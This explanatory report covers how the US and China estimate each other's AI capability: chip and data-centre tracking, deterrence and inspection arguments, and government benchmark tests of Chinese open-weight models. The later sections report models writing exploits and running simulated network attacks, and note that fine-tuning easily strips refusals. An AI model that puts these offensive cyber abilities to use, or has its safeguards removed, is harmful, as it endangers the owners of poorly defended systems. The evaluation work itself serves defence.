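# What Public Releases Reveal About a Rival's AI Capability

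## Why a rival's AI capability is hard to see, and where it shows

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is what the system can do, such as write software, solve mathematical problems or find weaknesses in a computer network. Governments try to estimate the capability of other countries' systems much as they estimate the strength of foreign armies, and the United States and China watch each other most closely. Each would most like to know the other's capability frontier, which is the most that any system the rival has can do at a given date, including systems outsiders cannot use. Outsiders cannot measure this directly. They can count much of the equipment that goes into AI and test some of the resulting products, but they have to infer the rest.

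The systems are large neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. A developer buys thousands of specialised chips and installs them in a data centre for a training run, in which an algorithm spends weeks or months adjusting the weights to fit a very large body of text and other data. Further training shapes the model's behaviour, and the developer then makes the model available to customers or its own staff. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, group the inputs into computing hardware ("compute"), data and algorithms, all of which still depend on skilled people.

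### From the chip to the finished model

Chips are the easiest input to trace because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all of the advanced ones, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) draw on counts by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even classified government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty.

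Sales records don't include the chips' locations, though, and Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has found the facilities that house only about 15% of those chips. The largest sites are easy to see because of their power lines and cooling equipment. One H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, draws 700 watts, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses about as much electricity as a small city and needs transmission lines to match. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection by satellite at about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s. At that size, a fairly small building has cooling equipment that would normally serve a very large one. At 1,000 H100s, the equipment looks like what is on the roof of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit inside a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

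That limit rests on a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every site below. Intelligence agencies may well do better. But deliberate concealment makes sites harder to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

An analyst who has found a data centre and estimated the number of chips inside still does not know what they compute, since the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' requests with an old one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to use measurements like power consumption to tell these workloads apart when a well-resourced state is trying to mislead the observer. Developers can also spread one training run over several sites, so no single building reveals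 its scale. Scher and Thiergart give this as one reason for preferring tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

Algorithms and data leave almost no trace outside the organisation because they consist of code, files and what staff know. A team can use a better training method without building anything. The weights produced by a training run are also a file, and outsiders learn nothing from them until the developer publishes them or sells access to the model, or someone steals a copy. Harack and colleagues conclude that most details of ongoing AI development are "invisible by default".

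Before a release, the inputs most relevant to a rival's AI capability are the hardest to see, partly for physical reasons. Chips and buildings are easier to see because they are bulky and come from a few suppliers, but they are general-purpose, and their number determines only how much computing a developer could do. What the developer achieves with that computing depends on algorithms and data, which are information that people can easily copy and hide.

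Compute still constrains secret programs. Harack and colleagues estimate that AI systems of even middling significance cost at least tens to hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a state with very few chips is unlikely to have a secret program at the frontier. A rival's chip count therefore gives a rough upper limit on what it could be doing unseen, though that limit rises whenever someone finds a more efficient method. Daley (2026) adds in *Proving the Negative* that recent "reasoning" models can gain new abilities by computing for longer on each question, with no new training run to detect. He still considers training compute defensible to monitor in the near term, but only as a warning sign.

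### Two ways of being wrong

How much this matters depends on what governments do with their estimates. The most dramatic proposed use is "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in early 2025 by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state is deterred from making an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by missile. For this to work, each side must know roughly how far the other has got.

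The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold challenges that assumption in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). He describes two errors an observer could make. In a false positive, the United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a nationwide cloud service, conclude that China is surging ahead in AI, and sabotage the harmless project, prompting China to retaliate. In a false negative, American agencies might not notice that a Chinese laboratory has adopted a powerful new model architecture until it is too late to respond. Arnold attributes both errors to reliance on compute, chips and data centres. He wants observers to give equal attention to new algorithms, architectures and more efficient learning from data, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.

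He also argues that progress may come in bursts too short for spies to report on, and that work spread over many laboratories and sites stretches any intelligence service. Espionage can itself escalate a rivalry, he adds, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can usually steal from it as well. A frightened government may also believe that the first state to build a vastly superhuman system will dominate the rest for good. If so, missing a real threat looks worse than attacking one that doesn't exist, and uncertainty alone becomes a reason to attack early.

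Most of this argument rests on scenarios, and the pressure to strike first depends on the premise that a lead would be decisive and permanent. If a lead is worth only some months of advantage, a state can recover from a false negative. Even without that premise, a government that overestimates its rival may rush out its own systems with too little testing, and one that underestimates its rival may prepare for the wrong attacks.

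Arnold thinks American companies are easier targets for spies because their security is lax, while Chinese laboratories, with their close ties to the government, are harder to infiltrate. But leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which American observers can examine without spying.

### Why inspection is not a simple remedy

The obvious way to reduce such errors would be for each side to let the other look. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states seldom agree to this. In their model one state is tempted to arm in secret while another monitors it, and the two can save the costs of an arms race or a war by making a deal. If the monitoring state relies only on its own spies and satellites, the deal can hold when

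δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and S is the total value the deal saves the two sides. G is what the cheater gains by arming successfully rather than being caught and punished, k is the cost of the effort, and δ discounts the future. The left side is the most a cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it hopes to win. Fast, decisive weapons raise the right side. Weapons that resemble civilian goods lower τ and therefore the left side. This is why Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar impact.

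AI looks more like the second case, at least in its algorithms. The formal model may even make AI seem easier to monitor than it is. In the model, monitoring can miss an arms programme but never detects one that does not exist, whereas in Arnold's example a stockpile of chips for a cloud service is mistaken for one.

Inspectors would raise τ, but they would also learn things that would help the inspecting state in a war, such as where a base is weak or who in the government is disloyal. A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if some level of access reveals enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep its word.

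Coe and Vaynman's main example is Iraq. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use access to overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew how skilled Iraq was at concealment, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them, and their misjudgement contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers managed to limit construction of capital ships, which each side could count through espionage without inspecting the other's shipyards.

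Daley applies the argument to AI. To check that a training run stayed below an agreed size, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilisation figures and network traffic. From these it could work out how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks lie, which facilities serve national security and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Daley thinks better analytical tools make this problem worse, because monitors can extract more secrets from the same innocuous records, and the inspected side responds by handing over less.

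Harack and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that a person walking through a data centre would see little beyond the layout, hardware and cabling, and that cryptographic methods could confirm that a computation followed the rules without exposing its contents. They disagree with Daley about whether such methods would hold up against a determined state, which Daley calls conjecture. Much of the equipment also does not exist yet. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, sensors attached to them and interviews with staff, and list a long research agenda for the technical ones. They mark only national intelligence activities as possibly feasible without the other side's cooperation.

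Commercial disclosure avoids the problem because the developer doesn't have to let anyone in. Companies publish models, sell access and advertise test results to win customers, investors and recruits, and a foreign government can read and test whatever any customer can. The developer has already accepted this exposure, but the weakness of relying on such disclosure is that the developer also chooses what to show and when.

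### Where capability surfaces

Developers disclose the most when they release an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download, run and modify. A foreign laboratory can study such a model for as long as it likes on its own machines, where the developer cannot watch or interfere. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and outsiders send it requests through an app or an API (a programming interface). They can test what the model does, subject to the developer's refusals and access rules, but see little of how it works.

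Developers also publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models, and technical reports that describe in varying detail how they built a system. Sometimes they announce a system and its results without letting the public use it. Investigators examining a cyberattack or a propaganda campaign may also find that the perpetrators relied on AI. Only this last kind of evidence reaches outsiders against the wishes of the people who produced it.

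Some of these channels show systems closer to the frontier than others. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Such public comparisons cannot include systems that a developer keeps entirely to itself.

Public releases give a lower bound on a developer's capability, since the developer can do at least this much and may be able to do more. Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that solves 60 out of 100 programming tasks, none of which could have been in its training data. An American tester now knows that the company can build a system that solves 60. The company may have another in the laboratory that solves 90, and a more skilful tester might have got the released model to solve 70. A Chinese tester who buys access to an American model is in the same position. Harack and colleagues note that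 a state can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is very hard, as Iraq found when it tried to show that it had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion.

A lower bound therefore helps with only one of Arnold's two errors. A strong release can correct an underestimate, provided that the test was sound and the ability was the developer's own. An overestimate can survive a weak release, because an observer can always suspect that the rival is holding back something better. Whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how far the channels lag behind the best system a state holds, and on whether a state could keep such a system off all of them, as proposals to restrict the release of advanced models would in part require.

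## Testing an open-weight model

Open-weight models are the easiest AI systems for an outsider to assess, because the tester has the same weights as the developer and can repeat a test when someone disputes the result. The US government has published several tests of Chinese open-weight models, and a Chinese laboratory could test an American one, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, in the same way.

A good example is the test of V4 Pro, which DeepSeek released in late April 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, published its results a week later (CAISI, 2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

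### Running the model

V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so CAISI ran it on Nvidia H200 and B200 chips in the cloud. A tester also has to choose settings that affect the score, such as how much text the model can take in and produce, how randomly it chooses words, and whether its earlier reasoning stays available late in a long task. CAISI used the values DeepSeek recommends and set the model to its highest reasoning effort.

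CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes this stage more fully, for a model from another Chinese company. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers. It sent no requests to Z.ai or to the companies that host the model commercially. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post from the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, points out that commercial hosts sometimes run open models with small faults that lower their scores. Sending requests to the developer's servers would also show the developer the test questions, which it could then train on. CAISI also matched the numerical precision of the weights to the version that Z.ai appeared to be running for its own customers, which stores each weight in 8 bits instead of 16.

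Before relying on its own results, the tester repeats one of the developer's tests. DeepSeek (2026) reported that V4 Pro scored 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and CAISI got 90%. A much lower score would have pointed to a mistake in CAISI's set-up. But the model answers GPQA-Diamond's short questions by reasoning alone, while several of the other benchmarks require it to use tools over many steps. A matching GPQA score therefore doesn't show that the tester's tools suit the model.

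### Tests under a fixed budget

CAISI then used nine benchmarks in five domains. Two are held out, meaning their tasks are unpublished and a model should not have trained on them. In PortBench, which CAISI built, the model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden test cases check whether the copy works. The other is a non-public set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation calls this set "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen the puzzles. The public benchmarks include SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real problems in open-source software, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

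On the coding and hacking benchmarks, the model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and trying again when something fails. CAISI gave every model the same simple harness, the software that supplies the tools and manages these steps. It also limited how much computing an agent could use, because a model usually does better when it can work for longer.

The limit is in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. CAISI counts each token the model writes in full and each distinct input token as 23% of a token. It then adds 2% of the total input, which includes text the model rereads at every step. The limit was 500,000 of these weighted tokens for SWE-bench Verified and one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond.

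The table gives the results for V4 Pro and two American models, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | Domain | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
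| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | All five | 800 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, but scored well below it on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The 32% for hacking is partly an estimate, because CAISI had results for only some of the puzzles and inferred the rest with a statistical model.

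### From nine tests to one number

A simple average of these percentages would depend heavily on how hard each benchmark happens to be, and older models may not have taken the newer tests. CAISI therefore uses a method based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It treats the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is at the same time. The formula is

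p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ, defined as σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises as θ moves above δ. The estimates of θ and δ are the values that best fit the whole record of successes and failures, which for the V4 evaluation covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

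The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model's odds of solving a task are e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels out the task's difficulty, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI rescales θ so that a 200-point increase triples the odds.

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, or 2.3 steps of 200, so its odds of solving a task are 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 12.5 to 1, a success rate of 12.5/13.5, or about 93%. On a harder task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 58% of the time. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so it would solve a task that V4 Pro solves half the time about 75% of the time. In later reports, CAISI has described the scale as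 ten times the odds for every 400 points, which is almost the same rule and still gives 93% for GPT-5.5.

These figures apply to a single task of a given difficulty. Differences between benchmark averages are usually smaller, because a benchmark also contains tasks that both models nearly always solve and tasks that neither can solve.

The formula also assumes that one number describes a model's ability at everything, which fits V4 Pro poorly. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 at mathematics and loses badly to it at abstract puzzles, so its overall deficit of 199 points doesn't describe the gap in any one skill. The deficit depends on how the tester weights the domains. CAISI weighted all five equally, so V4 Pro's one result in abstract reasoning counts as much as its three in mathematics together. The margin of ±28 points covers statistical uncertainty but not the choice of weights.

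When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it fitted a separate scale for cyber skills. The model's overall capability matched GPT-5.2, released six months before it, while its cyber capability matched Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The cyber figure is more useful to a government that mainly worries about cyberattacks.

### Two months behind or eight

CAISI estimates a model's lag by finding earlier American models with similar scores and checking when they were released. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI also estimated the lag from the benchmark results in DeepSeek's own technical report, where V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

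DeepSeek estimates that it is about three to six months behind the frontier, not two. Its report says that V4 Pro falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning. On DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, the report places V4 Pro close to Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reads the same report as an admission that V4 is comparable to models about half a year old. The developer and the tester therefore disagree by two to five months, rather than the six that comparing two with eight suggests.

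Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report. CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it could not change the benchmarks after seeing V4 Pro's results. The gap was widest on benchmarks DeepSeek had not reported, including both held-out ones. One would expect this if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known public tests or trained on some of their questions. *How far behind are open models* found the same pattern among open models generally, with a gap about twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. But private and public tests also measure different skills, and V4 Pro may simply be worse at porting software and solving abstract puzzles.

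A weakness of held-out tests is that outsiders cannot check them. DeepSeek can rerun GPQA-Diamond and dispute the result, but it cannot look for faulty or unfair tasks in PortBench. Outsiders have to trust CAISI, which works for a government that is competing with China. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between the two countries, with an index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, which showed a fairly steady one. The gap on that index has since widened, although Artificial Analysis changed its method in the meantime. By November 2026 the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

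The Commerce Department's presentation of CAISI's work shows the national interest at stake. When CAISI published an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". The same announcement, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, says that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Politics can also affect whether results are published. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, a former State Department official writes that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results sat inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders were indecisive.

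Committing to a suite in advance stops a tester from choosing which results to report, but a biased tester could still choose an unfavourable suite. Some signs suggest that CAISI did not do this with V4. It called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and found that it cost less to use than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 CAISI had found DeepSeek's models more expensive than a comparable American one. Anyone who doubts the public part of the evaluation can download V4 Pro and repeat it.

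### The joint test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the model's launch and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The agencies ran only some of their cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted.

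One was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent security flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to attack the software. It earns marks for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running any code on the target, the most serious outcome. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 did not reach the final stage on any of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20.

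The other test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attacker who already has a foothold must complete a chain of 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agencies gave K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later steps take longer and need more specialised knowledge, so these averages are only a rough measure of skill.

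K3 also finished the whole chain once in ten attempts. The two strongest American models had finished it six and seven times out of ten. With so few attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. But the one success shows that K3 can complete such an attack, and an attacker who can download the weights can keep trying. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it initial access. They added that their test network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built path to the goal.

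The security firm Irregular reached a similar verdict after running K3 on its own machines. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any challenge in Irregular's multi-stage attack benchmark, CyScenarioBench, but solved none in a harder suite of vulnerability research on real targets. By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had completed three of the 13 scenarios on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

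UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with versions of the American models that had the developers' external safeguards switched off. Public customers get versions with those safeguards on, so a Chinese agency testing the same models through a normal account would run into refusals and might measure a much smaller American lead.

### Why the score is a minimum

Releasing the weights makes it hard for a developer to exaggerate what its model can do. A company that publishes only scores could have used a stronger internal system or picked the best of many attempts, and outsiders could not easily find out. Once the weights are public, a rival can test the model on new tasks right away, and the developer cannot swap in a better model during the tests.

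Memorisation can inflate a model's results even when testers have its weights, so they still need held-out tasks. Irregular examined successful runs in which GLM-5.3 found weaknesses in open-source code. Code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of them, according to Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests*. The model may have been recalling published code rather than discovering the flaws.

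It is harder to rule out the opposite error, that the tester failed to bring out the model's full ability. Bringing out that ability with prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training is called elicitation, and its effect can be very large. In DeepSeek's tests on Apex, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the same V4 Pro weights scored 0.4% with reasoning switched off, 27.4% at high effort and 38.3% at maximum effort. Even a request about the format of answers can matter. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with a prompt from Z.ai that asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Without it, the model's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, which is more than the difference between most of the models in the mathematics rows above.

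Token limits are a likely cause of underestimates on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and CAISI measured 74%. DeepSeek let the model take up to 500 steps with up to 512,000 tokens of text in view. CAISI allowed 500,000 weighted tokens, with each reread token counted as 2% of a token. An agent that takes 200 steps with an average of 100,000 tokens in view rereads 20 million tokens, which would use 400,000 of that allowance. DeepSeek got 73.6% from V4 Pro with reasoning switched off, so CAISI's set-up may have lowered the score about as much as switching off reasoning did.

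CAISI says that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers' and gives the system prompt, harness and token budget as likely reasons. The comparison between models would still be fair if they all lost equally, but Opus 4.6, with 80.8% in DeepSeek's table and 79% in CAISI's, lost much less than V4 Pro. That may be because V4 Pro works best in the in-house harness DeepSeek used. DeepSeek denies that its model does well only in its own software, citing strong results on two outside benchmarks that involve a wide range of tools.

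Another test suggests that a Chinese model may seem far behind in a simple harness but be much closer in one designed for the job. The Israeli security firm A Security ran several models in its own system of four cooperating agents, which hunted for weaknesses in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses on average and did better than all the American models the firm tested. This is weaker evidence than the government tests, because the firm sells AI security tools, included no model from Anthropic, and ran its models through different hosting providers. Finding flaws in web applications is also a different skill from writing browser exploits.

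Under-elicitation probably does not explain all of the eight-month lag that CAISI reported. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles do not require tools, so an unfamiliar agent harness could hardly have caused that gap. Refusals also probably do not explain the weak cyber results of the other two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and K3. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in a sample of ten from ExploitBench, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

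Further training is the biggest thing these testers left out. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a model, meaning continue its training on new examples. Fine-tuning can easily remove a model's refusals, and CAISI did not test such a version of GLM-5.2. Fine-tuning can also add skill. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then training a single model to imitate them all. A state agency with enough chips and its own hacking data could train V4 Pro further on it, and a score of 32% on hacking puzzles is a poor guide to how good the result would be.

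## From open-weight models to a state's strongest system

Several organisations have calculated lags like CAISI's eight-month figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes such a lag as time for defenders to fix weaknesses with the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. But a lag compares models that outsiders can use, and a state's strongest system may not be one of them.

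### How analysts calculate a lag

The calculation needs a common scale, a list of release dates and a rule for matching models. Epoch AI publishes the scale and the dates for its Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The first closed model in the table to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, which scored 153.5. K2.6 was therefore five months behind.

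Under this rule, a tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scored 149.94, just under the 150.00 of OpenAI's GPT-5. Its match is therefore GPT-5, released exactly eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point more, its match would have been Gemini 3 Pro and its lag less than five months. A tenth of a point is well within the margin of error on these scores, which is several points.

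Using a trend line makes the estimated lag steadier, but it can also change the estimate. On a straight line between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, American models would have reached K2.6's score in late September 2025, which puts K2.6 almost seven months behind instead of five. CAISI fits one line for each country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model built to reason at length before answering. Each line includes only models that beat every earlier model from the same country.

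A single trend line works best when progress is steady, and it often isn't. In Epoch AI's table, the best closed score stayed at 150 from August to mid-November 2025, then rose almost eight points by early March 2026. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight points, since January 2026. It compares the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. An eight-point gap can therefore correspond to four months or more than eight, depending on which period the analyst uses to convert points into time.

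The estimated lag also depends on whether it is counted from a model's announcement or its release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached nearly the same score on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after the release and more than eleven months after the announcement. The announcement date is a better guide to when OpenAI had the capability, though the longer lag assumes that the version OpenAI announced was as good as the one it later sold.

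A lag also grows by a month every month until the trailing group releases something better. Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind when it came out in January 2026 and eight months behind by early April. K2.6 brought the lag back down to five months. All of these lags are longer than Epoch AI's four-month average for roughly the same period. Epoch must match models more loosely, perhaps by treating scores within the margin of error as equal.

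### Why the estimates of 2026 disagree

The table compares the main 2026 estimates. The two from later in the year come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which also gives an average lag of about three months as of October 2025.

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | May | Best open-weight and closed models since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | July | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
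| CAISI, cyber | July | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, narrow cyber tasks | July | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, simulated networks | July | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September | Open-weight and closed models | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier | 6–7 months |

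UK AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 differ because they come from different kinds of task. Its narrow tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a web application, at levels from novice to expert. On 70 of these, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. In "The Last Ones", the simulated network from the Kimi K3 test, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such networks to test on. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it cannot follow a plan for that long.

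A benchmark can also be too easy to show any lag. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on CAISI's three mathematics tests and beat Anthropic's newer Opus 4.8 on two of them. On PortBench, the unpublished test of porting software, it scored 42%, while Opus 4.6, which was four months older, scored 60%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. As with V4 Pro, the single figure for overall lag hides these differences.

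Both agencies put GLM-5.2's cyber skills at the level of Opus 4.6, at least on the narrower tests, so that match is fairly solid. Epoch AI's cyber index seems to conflict with it. A lag of six to seven months from GLM-5.3's launch in August 2026 goes back to January or February, about when Opus 4.6 came out. That would put GLM-5.3 at a level that CAISI thought the older GLM-5.2 had already reached. The two organisations use different tests, and GLM-5.3 does much better on some cyber tests than on others, which may explain the difference.

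The lag measures how long ago the leader reached the level that the trailing group has just reached, so a short lag also doesn't mean that the trailing group will soon reach the leader's current level. UK AISI found that the lag in cyber skills had fallen from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven months. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill it had ever measured. On ExploitBench, the browser-exploit test, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Mythos Preview 57%. UK AISI warns that its lag estimate does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

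Other estimates compare countries instead of open and closed models. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests. Both figures are higher than Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so comparing countries instead is unlikely to explain the difference. The estimates probably cover different periods or match models differently.

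### The release of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a useful case because Z.ai launched the model without releasing its weights. On 14 August 2026 the company announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026). Customers could use the model through an API in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had also put a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, on OpenRouter and other platforms under the name Ox Alpha before saying whose it was.

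Z.ai's own scores show GLM-5.3 lagging Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model, on two cybersecurity tests but not on a third. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 84.5% and Mythos 5 83.8% on CyberGym, which tests vulnerability detection. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78%. In a timed test on ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

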